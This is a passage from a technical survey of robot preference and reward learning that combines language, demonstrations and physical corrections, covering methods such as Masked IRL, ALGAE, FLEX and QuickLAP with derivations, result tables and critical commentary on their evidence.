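"Stay away", said by the person at the desk, doesn't specify whether the robot should avoid the laptop, the table or the person, so it isn't enough to choose a mask. Hwang and colleagues use the demonstration to resolve the ambiguity. They give a second language model, GPT-5, the instruction, the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two endpoints, and use it to generate a guess at what the person meant.

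In the mug example, the curved path goes farther from the laptop and closer to the person than the straight one does. Only the greater distance from the laptop fits "stay away", so the full instruction is "Stay away from the laptop". If the person had said "stay close" while demonstrating the same curve, the full instruction would have been "Stay close to the person". When several readings fit, GPT-5 returns all of them, and each one becomes a training example.

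The prompt contains hand-written advice that the language model should consider horizontal distance for a bulky object such as a person, and height for the table. A new kind of object might need new advice.

The researchers tested this on six preferences for staying near or away from the table, the laptop or the person. Half the instructions left out the object ("Stay close") and half left out the relation ("Table"). GPT-5's suggestions included the right instruction in 76.4% of cases. It returned 1.12 suggestions on average, so it seldom offered an alternative when it was wrong.

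The next table shows how good GPT-4o's masks were for each kind of instruction. Precision is the share of the numbers GPT-4o marked relevant that were relevant, recall is the share of the relevant numbers it marked, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

| Instruction | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Clarified by GPT-5 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Clear from the start | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

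Clarification mainly removed irrelevant numbers from the mask. It didn't improve recall, probably because a wrong clarification makes the mask mark the wrong object. Even with clear instructions, about a fifth of the numbers that GPT-4o marked were irrelevant. Marking an irrelevant number is a milder mistake than missing a relevant one, because it only allows the reward to depend on something it shouldn't, whereas training discourages the reward from using a relevant number that the mask leaves out.

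On preferences outside the training set, Masked IRL with clarified instructions had a 21.4% higher win rate than language-conditioned IRL with ambiguous instructions. That figure combines the benefits of masking and clarification. It is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers ran the clarification five times and trained on the most accurate round, which a robot in a home could not identify.

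The comparison with the shortest path assumes that the person would have taken that path if nothing else mattered. If someone guides the arm in a wide arc because it is awkward to hold, GPT-5 may infer a preference that the person doesn't have.

In the test on a physical robot, two experts guided the arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences. (MIT AeroAstro's *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details*, an account for general readers, mentions 50 demonstrations, which appears to be the number of preferences.) The test measured regret, the true reward lost when the robot picks the trajectory that its learned reward ranks highest instead of the best one. Masked IRL had 59.4% lower regret than language-conditioned IRL when its masks were perfect and 44.8% lower when they came from GPT-4o, so errors in the masks removed about a quarter of the improvement.

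One test instruction was to stay close to the table surface and away from the human's face. According to the *Masked IRL* project page, language-conditioned IRL often failed to do both, while Masked IRL did both and also kept the cup upright.

### ALGAE adds missing features

A mask can only choose from what the designer has already included. If the reward is a weighted sum and the feature that matters is missing from it, neither a mask nor a demonstration can make up for the omission. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, present ALGAE, a method that finds missing features and writes them as program code. It works in a loop:

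1. The robot computes its best trajectory under the current features and weights.
2. GPT-4o receives this trajectory, the person's demonstration, a short description of the task and the positions of the objects. It names the one feature that best explains what the demonstration did better.
3. GPT-4o writes code that calculates the feature from the raw state.
4. IRL fits new weights to the demonstrations, using the enlarged list of features.
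5. If the robot's new best trajectory still differs too much from the demonstration, the loop starts again.

In ALGAE, the person only gives demonstrations and doesn't describe any features. The language model describes them instead, using its common sense about coffee, laptops and house plants.

Four of the tests used a simulated arm carrying a coffee cup, with a different hidden preference in each. The table gives the results after the researchers moved the relevant object, scored from 0 (the worst possible trajectory) to 1 (the best).

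| Method | Avoid the laptop | Stay low over the table | Keep the cup upright | Avoid the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALGAE | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| All features proposed at once, weights by IRL | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Features and weights both from GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| IRL on the raw state | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Random trajectory | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

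IRL on the raw 97-dimensional state did hardly better than picking a trajectory at random, which supports choosing features before fitting weights. The choice has to be selective, because demonstrations were a good source of weights only when the feature list was short. When GPT-4o proposed all its features at once without seeing a demonstration, it included many irrelevant ones. IRL then set the weights no better than GPT-4o did by guessing, and clearly worse on two of the four tasks.

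ALGAE's advantage was large for the laptop but absent for avoiding the person, where GPT-4o's own features and weights scored just as well.

Peng and colleagues also tried ALGAE on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. From three demonstrations per task, ALGAE learned preferences such as holding a watering can at a particular height above the pot or keeping a wet rag away from a textbook. It outperformed the features and weights from GPT-4o by a larger margin than in simulation, because GPT-4o tended to include the distance to every object in a cluttered room as a feature.

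In the simulated experiments, the program compared trajectories on the true features to decide whether to stop the loop. A real robot wouldn't know those features, and the paper suggests that a person could make that decision instead. It also states that ALGAE works only when the language model's expectations agree with what the person wants.

### From "avoid laptops" to "avoid electronics"

A feature can also be too narrow. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that sees someone keep a coffee cup away from a laptop and learns to avoid laptops, when the person wanted to keep liquids away from anything water would damage. Such a robot might well carry the cup over a phone.

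GIFT changes how the robot interprets new objects without changing the learned reward. A language model first compares the demonstrations with shortest paths and summarises the person's intent. In a new scene, it decides which objects play the same role under that intent as objects from training, and the program treats each one as its training counterpart. If the intent is to pack art supplies and the demonstration involved a paintbrush, modelling clay counts as a paintbrush. Matching by appearance picks a dish scrubber instead, and matching by words picks a toothbrush. In four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects, matching by intent worked better than either.

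FLEX, from *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), combines broadening with the two other kinds of edit. ALGAE could add features, and an earlier system from Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, could hide irrelevant parts of the state, but neither did both. In FLEX, the person watches the robot's current best trajectory and types a correction. GPT-4o then edits the feature list in a fixed order:

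1. ADD checks whether the current features cover the correction. If they don't, GPT-4o names a new feature and writes its code.
2. GENERALIZE extracts the intent behind the correction and replaces narrow features with broader ones, such as distance to electronic devices instead of distance to the laptop.
3. MASK goes through the features one at a time and removes those that no longer matter.

The order allows a new feature to go through all three steps. Demonstrations then set the weights for the edited list by IRL.

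The method rests on an explicit assumption about corrections. If Φ* and w* are the features and weights the person has in mind, and Φ and w are the robot's, then

P(ℓ | Φ*, w*, Φ, w) = P(ℓ | Φ*, Φ)

In other words, what the person says depends only on the two lists of features and not on how much any feature matters.

### Testing the three edits

The first tests used a 9-by-9 grid. In the kitchen version, the correction is "Don't burn yourself on the stove", and the robot starts with a faulty list of features. For example, if the list contains the goal, the stove and the fridge, the right edits may be to remove the fridge and broaden the stove to all heat sources. Seven scenarios cover every combination of the three edits.

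The researchers compared FLEX with ALGAE, with a method that has GPT-4o list every feature it can and then masks the irrelevant ones, and with a method that uses a single prompt to get the whole corrected list. Scores again run from 0 to 1.

| Edits needed | FLEX | ALGAE | Mask from a full list | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Generalise | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
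| Mask | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Add and generalise | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Add and mask | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Mask and generalise | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

Broadening a feature was the hardest single edit for FLEX. ALGAE and the full-list method also did much worse on it than on adding or masking alone. The harm from an irrelevant feature depended on the rest of the list. ALGAE can't remove features, but it lost only 0.05 when an irrelevant feature was the sole problem, compared with 0.41 when another feature was also missing.

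The single prompt used the same language model as FLEX, so its erratic scores suggest that much of FLEX's success comes from dividing the task into separate questions.

The correction alone doesn't determine the right edit, since three of the kitchen scenarios start with the same features and the same correction but call for different edits. GPT-4o must therefore rely on the rest of its prompt, which describes the scene and lists earlier corrections. In 105 separate trials, ADD was wrong 8.6% of the time, GENERALIZE 5.7% and MASK 3.8%. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would lead to at least one wrong edit. Some wrong edits may do no visible harm until the scene changes.

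### Five corrections in a row

The second set of tests used a simulated Franka arm and a series of five corrections, each applied to the features left by the one before. In the coffee version, the person wants to keep the cup away from all electronic devices:

1. Only a bowl is on the table. The person wrongly thinks it matters and says, "Go near the bowl." FLEX adds the bowl.
2. A laptop appears, and the person says, "Don't spill on my laptop." FLEX adds the laptop.
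3. The bowl now overlaps with the laptop, so the robot is drawn towards one and away from the other. The person says, "Wait, ignore the bowl now," and FLEX removes the bowl.
4. A phone lies next to the laptop. The robot avoids both, because a path that avoids the laptop also avoids the phone. The person is satisfied.
5. The laptop is gone, and a robot that had only learned about laptops would carry the coffee over the phone. The person says, "Don't spill on my phone too," and FLEX broadens the feature to electronic devices.

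The fourth stage is the mug problem again, and the fifth exposes it.

After each correction, the researchers tested the robot on all five scenes. FLEX learned the true reward after one or two corrections and kept performing well, while the other methods needed more corrections and got worse as irrelevant features built up. This speed means FLEX often broadened a feature before the person had mentioned a second object. The broader feature was correct in the coffee task and in two similar tasks, where the arm had to keep a candle away from flammable things and a bowling ball away from fragile ones. But if someone worried about a laptop and not about a cheap calculator, the robot would make needless detours around the calculator.

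In the user study, 12 people each gave five corrections to FLEX, ALGAE and the full-list method. They watched a simulated robot because some of the other methods made the arm move erratically. The researchers told them what to prefer and showed them the ideal trajectory next to the robot's current one. Participants rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for task performance (p = 0.035), understanding what they wanted (p = 0.006) and avoiding unintended changes (p = 0.047). They rated it significantly higher than the full-list method only for understanding (p = 0.031). Its ratings for ease of use and collaboration were not significantly higher than either method's.

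The researchers then combined the participants' corrections with demonstrations that experts had recorded on a physical Franka arm. FLEX learned the right reward by the end of the sequence. Real people's wording therefore seems good enough for choosing features, at least when they can see the ideal trajectory while they type. The study does not show whether the same people could have provided good enough demonstrations.

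### Unusual preferences and matters of degree

The paper on FLEX acknowledges that GPT-4o's common sense fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. The user study could not reveal this failure because it assigned every participant sensible preferences, such as keeping coffee away from electronics.

Some unusual preferences should cause no difficulty. If a person wants the mug right next to the laptop, distance to the laptop is still the relevant feature, and the demonstrations can give its weight the opposite sign. But common sense can also produce the wrong list of features. If the wooden bowl on the table is an heirloom that the person wants the robot to avoid, and MASK removes it as irrelevant, the demonstrations can't restore it, because FLEX deletes features, whereas Masked IRL only penalises them. The person has to notice the problem and mention the bowl again.

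Broadening a feature has a similar drawback. Once the laptop and the phone belong to one feature, they share one weight, so no demonstration can teach the robot that the laptop matters more.

A robot could ask about preferences it can't guess. In *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024) have the language model suggest hidden preferences that would explain a change in the person's behaviour, and query the person when it is uncertain. That helps only if the model detects when it is uncertain, and it may be confident but wrong about a preference that contradicts common sense.

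FLEX also discards what a correction says about how much a feature should matter. Suppose the robot already avoids the laptop but passes 20 centimetres from it, and the person says, "Stay even further away from the laptop." The feature list already includes distance to the laptop, so ADD changes nothing, and neither do the other two operations. The weights come from the same demonstrations as before, so the robot passes at 20 centimetres again. The assumption that corrections carry no information about weights is false for this sentence, and people are likely to say such things once a robot behaves roughly as they want. To increase the distance, they would have to demonstrate a wider detour.

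The experiments hardly test how well demonstrations can weight features. In the Masked IRL simulations, every relevant feature had a weight of +1 or −1, so the learner never had to work out how much more one relevant feature mattered than another. In each of ALGAE's main tests, a single feature was missing. The evidence that language helps to choose features is therefore much stronger than the evidence that a few demonstrations are enough to weight them.

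Information about how strongly to weight a feature can also come from language or physical corrections. The 2024 method for comparative language feedback can raise a weight directly when someone asks for more distance. A push on the robot's arm shows roughly how far the person wants it to move, and a relevance mask can limit which features the push affects.

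## Combining spoken and physical corrections in one update

Robots traditionally treat a push as a disturbance, so an arm gives way while someone pushes it and returns to its old path when they let go. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) argues that a push is instead information about how the robot should do its task. Its user study suggested that learning from pushes improves the robot's performance and reduces the effort needed to correct it. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) develops the idea further and tries to reduce unintended learning, since people often push imprecisely.

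Even a precise push can teach a robot something the person didn't intend, because a push almost always changes several features at once.

### Why a push is ambiguous

Suppose a car is heading for a traffic cone at the right-hand edge of its lane, and the person steers half a lane width to the left. The car is now farther from the cone, as intended, but it is also no longer centred in its lane. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a driving simulator in which lane alignment is 1 minus the square of the car's distance from the lane centre, measured in lane widths, so alignment falls from 1 to 0.75. If there is a puddle on the left, the car also gets closer to it.

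Someone who wanted to change lanes could have made the same movement. A learner given only the push will raise the weight on distance from the cone, but also lower the weights on lane alignment and distance from the puddle. On the next road, where there may be no cone, the car will be more likely to leave its lane and drive through puddles.

One remedy is to let each push change a single feature, which is the idea behind *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time*, whose abstract appears in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018). But the robot then has to guess from the push alone which feature the person meant, unless the person can also name it aloud.

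### Deriving the update

QuickLAP, short for Quick Language-Action Preference learning, combines the push and the remark in one formula. The reward is a weighted sum of features, as in DemPref, and after a correction the program estimates how much to change each weight. The change for feature i is dᵢ, so the current weight wᵢ becomes wᵢ + dᵢ.

The push provides the first piece of evidence. Let τ_R be the trajectory the robot had planned and τ_H the trajectory after the person's correction. QuickLAP scores the correction with the Boltzmann-rational model and subtracts a penalty for effort:

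P(τ_H | τ_R, w) ≈ exp(w · Δφ − λ‖τ_H − τ_R‖²)

Here w is a candidate list of weights, Δφ = φ(τ_H) − φ(τ_R) is the change in the features, and λ sets how strongly people avoid large corrections. The formula compares the corrected trajectory only with the robot's plan, to avoid summing over every trajectory the person could have chosen. The effort penalty is the same for all weightings, so it does not affect the result. Only Δφᵢ · dᵢ remains in the logarithm for feature i, and this term favours changing the weight in the direction the push changed the feature.

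The remark provides the second piece. The language model GPT-4o receives a transcript of it together with Δφ, and the program calls the model twice. The first call returns a relevance mask like the one in Masked IRL, with an entry rᵢ of 1 or 0 for each feature. The second call also receives the mask and the current weights. It returns μᵢ, a proposed change to the weight, and mᵢ, a confidence between 0 and 1. QuickLAP treats μᵢ as a noisy reading of the change the person wants:

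μᵢ ~ N(dᵢ, σᵢ²), with σᵢ = k(1 − mᵢ) / (ε + mᵢ)

N(a, b) is a normal distribution with mean a and variance b. The constant k is a scale factor, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The language variance σᵢ² is close to zero when confidence is near 1 and very large when confidence is near 0.

This Gaussian likelihood replaces a model of how people choose their words, which Abi Nader and colleagues consider infeasible for free speech. It resembles the sentiment regression that Sumers and colleagues used in the game of coloured shapes. Their noise variance was a single constant, whereas in QuickLAP, GPT-4o in effect sets a new variance for each feature and each remark.

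The last ingredient is a prior. Before the correction, the program expects each weight to stay roughly where it is, and the mask determines how firmly:

dᵢ ~ N(0, 1/Λᵢ), with Λᵢ = 1 / (α(rᵢ + ε′))

Λᵢ is the prior precision, the inverse of the prior variance. The constant α sets the variance for features that the remark concerns, and ε′ is another very small number. With the paper's settings of α = 1 and ε′ = 0.000001, the precision is about 1 for those features and a million for the rest, so the weights of the rest barely change.

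Adding the logarithms of the three parts gives

log P(dᵢ | push, remark) = Δφᵢ · dᵢ − ½Λᵢdᵢ² − (μᵢ − dᵢ)² / (2σᵢ²) + constant

The most probable change is the value of dᵢ at which the slope of this expression is zero:

Δφᵢ − Λᵢdᵢ + (μᵢ − dᵢ)/σᵢ² = 0

Solving for dᵢ gives the QuickLAP update:

dᵢ = (σᵢ²Δφᵢ + μᵢ) / (Λᵢσᵢ² + 1)

The update has a closed form, so the program can calculate it without a search. As the language variance grows, the update approaches Δφᵢ/Λᵢ, the physical-only rule from Bajcsy and colleagues. As the variance shrinks to zero, the update approaches μᵢ and the effect of the push disappears.

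### One correction, worked through

Suppose the steering correction raises distance from the cone by 0.40 and lowers lane alignment by 0.25 and distance from the puddle by 0.10. The person says, "Stay away from the cones." GPT-4o marks only the cone feature and proposes raising its weight by 1.5, with a language variance of 0.1. The table shows how each method would change the weights. (The numbers are invented, but the formulas are the paper's.)

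| Feature | Push alone | Push with mask | QuickLAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the cone | +0.40 | +0.40 | +1.40 |
| Lane alignment | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Distance from the puddle | −0.10 | 0 | 0 |

The mask prevents the two unintended changes, and the proposed shift μ then makes the intended change 3.5 times as large. GPT-4o therefore estimates how much the cone matters as well as identifying the feature. When masks were used with demonstrations, the demonstrations determined the size of the weights.

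The formula can also handle a push and a remark that disagree. Take a feature with prior precision 1, a push worth −1 and a spoken shift of +1. This could be someone who says "stay away from the cone" while steering towards it. With k = 1, the results are as follows:

| GPT-4o's confidence | Language variance | Change in the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 0.1 | +0.82 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.24 | 10 | −0.82 |

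In the first row, the change is (0.1 × (−1) + 1) / (1 × 0.1 + 1) = 0.9/1.1. The confidence score alone determines whether the robot becomes more or less careful around cones. In the middle row, the two signals cancel out, but the update still increases certainty about the weight.

The confidence score is therefore crucial, but it is just a number that GPT-4o writes when prompted to "be conservative". The derivation assumes that the proposed shifts are right on average and that the confidence reflects the model's real uncertainty. Abi Nader and colleagues call calibration an open challenge and suggest perturbing the confidence values to test how much the results depend on them.

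Because GPT-4o's input includes how the push changed the features, the push also influences μ and so enters the update twice. Including these changes helps GPT-4o interpret vague remarks. If someone shouts "Stay away!" near a cone and a puddle, GPT-4o can check which distance the push increased.

The experiments also capped the proposed shift at five times the size of Δφᵢ to keep the learning stable. A remark could therefore strengthen or reverse the effect of a push on a feature, but it could not affect a feature that the push left unchanged. If someone steered away from a cone and said, "And watch out for puddles as well," the robot would learn nothing about puddles unless the steering had also changed its distance from a puddle.

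A wrong mask does less lasting damage than deleting a feature would. If GPT-4o mistakenly gives the cone feature a 0, the feature's weight stays almost fixed for that correction, but the program makes a new mask for the next one. The mask also doesn't completely prevent changes to features marked 0. If the second call returns a confidence of exactly 1, the language variance is zero and the formula returns μ regardless of the mask. The request for conservative scores makes this unlikely.

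### Simulated corrections

Abi Nader and colleagues published a later version of the work at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems, with experiments on a robot arm as well as a car. They tested four methods:

- The push-only method uses the rule from Bajcsy and colleagues.
- The masked method lets the push change only the features that the remark concerns, and ignores μ and the confidence.
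- The language-only method leaves the push out of the formula, but GPT-4o still sees Δφ in its prompt.
- QuickLAP uses everything.

The error was the mean squared difference between the learned and true weight vectors, after each was scaled to length one. It reflects the relative importance of the features but not whether the robot would behave differently.

In the manipulation simulation, an arm carries a red block to a goal while avoiding a green block that sits on the shortest path. Going around it takes the arm farther from the goal, so a push that makes the movement safer also makes it less direct. The simulated person says one of six things, from "Avoid the obstacle" to "AHH!"

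| Method | Error in the manipulation simulation |
|---|---|
| Push only | 0.1018 |
| Push with mask | 0.1000 |
| Language only | 0.0427 |
| QuickLAP | 0.0444 |

QuickLAP reduced the error by about 56% compared with the push alone. The mask alone reduced it by less than 2%, so almost all the improvement came from GPT-4o's proposed shifts. Choosing the right feature apparently helped little here without an estimate of how far to move its weight.

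The driving simulation had four scenes. The simulated person intervened up to four times per drive, and a planner that knew the true weights produced each steering correction. Because these corrections had none of a real driver's clumsiness, the push-only method's errors came from the ambiguity of the push and the limits of the rule, not from bad steering. The table below gives the errors after four corrections, averaged over six phrasings.

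| Scene | Push only | Push with mask | QuickLAP | Reduction from push only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes with a cone | 0.692 | 0.478 | 0.207 | 70% |
| Two lanes with a cone and a puddle | 0.594 | 0.303 | 0.076 | 87% |
| Three lanes with a cone, a puddle and a car | 0.450 | 0.418 | 0.347 | 23% |
| Four lanes with several obstacles | 0.319 | 0.288 | 0.206 | 35% |

According to the abstract, QuickLAP reduces the error by "over 70%" compared with both physical-only and simpler multimodal methods. Compared with using the push alone, that figure holds in the two-lane scenes, but the average reduction across all four scenes is 54%. Compared with the masked method, it holds only in the scene with a cone and a puddle, where the reduction is 75% and the results varied a lot between phrasings. The first version of the abstract applied the figure only to driving. The conference version also applies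 it to manipulation, where it does not hold.

The gains were probably smaller in the busier scenes because the simulated person's six phrasings were all meant as warnings about the cone. In the two-lane scenes, the true weight on distance from the cone was twice as large as any other, so a robot that learned to avoid cones had learned most of what mattered. In the busier scenes, the person cared more about other cars (a weight of 50) than about cones (40), but never deliberately mentioned the cars.

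After one correction, QuickLAP's error was already lower than the error the push-only and masked methods reached after four. Vague language also reduced the error. Averaged over the four scenes, QuickLAP's error was 0.277 when the person said "Be careful" and 0.167 when they said "Steer clear of the cone", compared with 0.514 for the push alone.

However, the language-only method did as well as QuickLAP. Its error in the four-lane scene was 0.202, compared with 0.206 for QuickLAP, and it was also slightly ahead in the manipulation task. Including the push in the formula therefore brought no measurable benefit in these cases.

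The "language-only" method still relies on the push, but GPT-4o, rather than the formula, interprets it. When Abi Nader and colleagues gave GPT-4o the remark without the feature changes or the current weights, the error rose considerably, because the model could not tell what "Careful!" or "Stay away!" referred to.

### Twelve experts and fifteen drivers

In a pilot study, 12 expert users first saw the trajectory they were supposed to teach. They then corrected a simulated Franka arm with a SpaceMouse, a controller for moving things in three dimensions, while explaining their corrections aloud. QuickLAP and the language-only method both had lower errors than the push alone, and their errors were similar, as in the simulation. Abi Nader and colleagues give no p-values for the pilot.

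The larger study had 15 participants, aged 22 to 35, who drove the simulated car with a gaming wheel and pedals. They came from the local campus community. Many had a technical background, but the researchers classed them as non-experts. Each participant used three methods, each in a different scene, and the researchers varied the order and which method went with which scene. In each round, the participant watched the ideal driving, corrected the car and then watched what it had learned.

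| Average result | Push only | Language only | QuickLAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Understandable | 2.03 | 3.40 | 3.83 |
| Easy to use | 2.00 | 2.17 | 2.53 |
| Predictable | 2.30 | 2.37 | 2.80 |
| Collaborative | 2.40 | 3.23 | 3.50 |
| Overall rank (3 is best) | 1.67 | 1.80 | 2.53 |

QuickLAP's error was significantly lower than that of the push-only method (p = 0.040) and the language-only method (p = 0.015). Participants also ranked it significantly higher than both (p = 0.022 and p = 0.048). They found it significantly more understandable (p = 0.023) and collaborative (p = 0.029) than the push-only method. The differences in ease of use and predictability were not significant, and on the seven-point scale all three methods scored poorly on both.

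The result for collaboration is weaker than the p-value suggests. The first version of the paper also reports an overall test of whether the three methods differed on this rating, F(2, 28) = 2.714 with p = 0.048. But that F value corresponds to a p-value of about 0.084, which isn't significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. The paper's overall tests for understandability and error don't have this problem.

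With real drivers, QuickLAP reduced the error by about a fifth compared with either alternative, much less than the average of 54% in simulation. The researchers mainly attribute the smaller reduction to language, though differences in scene difficulty also added some noise to the comparison. The simulated remarks corresponded closely to features. For example, "steer clear of the cone" translates directly into a higher weight on distance from the cone. Real people said things like "move to the right lane", but none of the six driving features represents which lane the car is in. The lane feature only measures how well the car stays in the middle of its current lane.

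In the terms used for the mushroom game, "move to the right lane" is an instruction, while QuickLAP is designed for something closer to a description. It has to convert every remark into changes to the reward weights. When GPT-4o's confidence in that conversion is low, the language variance rises and the push has more influence. The language-only method can't use the push to compensate because its formula doesn't include it.

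The interface may also have put the language-only method at a disadvantage. Abi Nader and colleagues asked participants to use only the feedback the current method needed, but participants had to move the wheel to start each five-second recording. In the language-only rounds, some people may have turned the wheel just to start talking. The feature changes in GPT-4o's prompt would then have been less informative than in the simulation, where every remark came with an ideal correction. The study can't separate this effect from that of indirect wording.

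QuickLAP also takes time to process speech. The researchers report about one second for recording, one to two seconds for transcription and 0.4 to 1.5 seconds for each of the two GPT-4o calls, or roughly three to six seconds in total. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour would cover 40 to 80 metres before it had learned from the remark. The driver can still steer around the first cone, but the car might reach a second one before the update is ready. The researchers expect smaller models running in parallel to bring the delay below one second.

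### "Stay away" and "coin"

One participant in the driving study told the robot to "stay away" from an obstacle while mistakenly moving it towards the obstacle. A learner that used only the push would have lowered the weight on keeping clear of the obstacle. Abi Nader and colleagues report that QuickLAP balanced the two signals and avoided this error. The worked example has the same kind of conflict, and any confidence of 0.5 or more there prevents the weight from falling.

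Another participant mispronounced "cone" as "coin". GPT-4o had a description of the driving features, which included cones but not coins, and the system interpreted the remark correctly. A program that matched words to features from a fixed list, like the one in the coloured-shapes game, would probably have missed it.

Both incidents are anecdotes. The researchers did not systematically test contradictory input, and they list a quantitative analysis of it as future work. In the "stay away" case, the words were right and the steering was wrong, so giving weight to the words helped. If a driver steers correctly but names the wrong obstacle, a high confidence score would do harm. GPT-4o might detect the mismatch and lower its confidence, since its input includes how the push changed the features, but two incidents are too few to tell how often it would.

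## Adding phrases, reasons and named criteria to comparisons

In QuickLAP, drivers could explain a correction while they made it. People who answer comparison questions usually can't explain their choice, so the learner receives at most one bit of information per answer.

Programs can now generate comparisons in bulk without human judgments. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model on more than a million trajectories from 21 robot platforms. It generated the comparisons automatically, for example by pairing a successful attempt with a failed one or with a video that partly runs backwards. Such comparisons can teach a robot what progress on a task looks like, but not how far from the laptop a particular person wants the mug.

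Other researchers have tried to learn more from each answer by letting people say how a movement should change, give a reason for a choice, or judge the two trajectories on several named criteria.

### Phrases such as "move farther from the stove"

In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, the person watches one trajectory instead of two and types a phrase. The method treats the phrase as a comparison between that trajectory and a hypothetical improved one. To represent the improved trajectory, the program needs a shared space in which trajectories and phrases are both vectors.

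It learns this space in advance from pairs of trajectories, each with a phrase that describes how they differ. The phrase doesn't express a preference. "Move faster" is the right label whenever the second trajectory is faster, even if nobody wants a faster robot. A neural network turns each trajectory into a vector φ(τ), and T5, a pretrained language model, turns the phrase into a vector ψ. Training minimises

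L_align = −log σ(ψ · (φ(τ_B) − φ(τ_A)))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The loss is small when the phrase points in the direction from trajectory A to trajectory B. A second term keeps the trajectory vectors no longer than about 1 and the phrase vectors close to length 1.

In simulations of one arm picking up a cube and another pressing a button, the phrase pointed in the right direction for 84.9% and 82.9% of the test examples, respectively.

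When a person then watches a trajectory τ and types a phrase, the imagined improvement has the vector φ(τ) + ψ. The learner draws two conclusions and applies the Bradley-Terry model to both:

- The person prefers the imagined trajectory to the one they saw.
- The person also prefers it to the trajectories that other phrases would have produced, because otherwise they would have said something else.

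For the second conclusion, the program samples other phrases from a stored list.

The mug example shows how much each conclusion contributes. Suppose the space has one direction for keeping clear of the laptop and another for staying near the person, and the person says, "Keep farther from the laptop," so ψ = (1,0). The first conclusion has probability 0.73 under hypothesis A ("avoid the laptop") and 0.5 under hypothesis B ("stay near the person"). If the sampled alternative is "come closer to me", or (0,1), the second conclusion has probability 0.73 under A and 0.27 under B. Together they favour A by a factor of 4, compared with 2.7 for the ordinary comparison between a path that avoids the laptop and one that stays near the person. On a logarithmic scale, nearly three-quarters of the evidence comes from the second conclusion, which is based on what the person didn't say.

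Like the speaker models for mushrooms, this method depends on people choosing the most useful thing to say. The two conclusions overlap because they come from the same phrase, and the later version of the method adds a constant that sets how much the second one counts.

Every phrase vector has a length of about 1, so "a little farther" and "much farther" can differ in direction but hardly in size, which limits what the learner can infer about degree. If the reward is linear in the shared space, the trajectory also cancels out of the first conclusion, so the phrase has the same effect whether the arm passed 5 or 50 centimetres from the stove. The learned reward is a neural network, so it can in principle avoid this, but only with enough examples.

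### The spoon and the pan

Ten people taught a WidowX arm to take a spoon off a hook without passing over a pan on the stove. They gave 20 rounds of feedback in phrases and 20 in comparisons, with half the group starting with phrases and half with comparisons. After every five rounds, they rated the trajectory that the learned reward ranked highest.

The language method scored 23.9% higher than comparisons, averaged over the attributes in the survey. Participants took 11.3% less time per answer with language, even though they had to type, because they had only one trajectory to watch. Their ratings of the robot over the whole session were also significantly higher with language (p < 0.05), although the ratings dipped between the fifth and tenth rounds.

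| Participants who found the method | Phrases | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Time-efficient | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Adaptable | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Convenient | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The study tested the shared space under favourable conditions. Participants were asked to aim for a robot that picked up the spoon and avoided the pan, and they could choose its speed. The training phrases described the same three features, namely success with the spoon, distance from the pan and speed. The results suggest that the method can handle people's own wording for features it has already learned. They don't show whether it can handle a phrase about a new object, such as a kettle, and the paper acknowledges that the model is limited to objects in its training data.

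In that study, the program chose at random which trajectory to show. In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead choose it by information gain, the criterion Bıyık and colleagues used for comparison questions. A slow movement directly over the pan is a good choice, because someone who cares about the pan will mention it, while someone who cares about speed will ask for more speed.

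Because people can respond with any phrase instead of choosing between two answers, the program needs a model of what they say. Hirota and colleagues assume that people tend to choose phrases that point from the trajectory they saw towards their ideal one. They also assume that the reward is linear in the shared space and that the weights and trajectory vectors all have a length of about 1. The ideal trajectory then has the same vector as the weights, so a guess about the weights is also a guess about the ideal. But that trajectory may not exist. The robot in the user studies had only 32 trajectories to choose from, and the researchers suspect that some participants never got the movement they wanted because it wasn't one of them.

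In simulation, active choice led to faster reward learning than random choice. In a further study with ten people, it raised the average subjective score by 8.31%. This gain is useful but smaller than the gain from replacing comparisons with phrases in the first study.

A learner can also add language to comparisons. MAPLE (Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, 2024) uses a language model to represent a probability distribution over possible preference functions, and conditions that distribution on both remarks and rankings of trajectory pairs.

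### Treating unmentioned features as irrelevant

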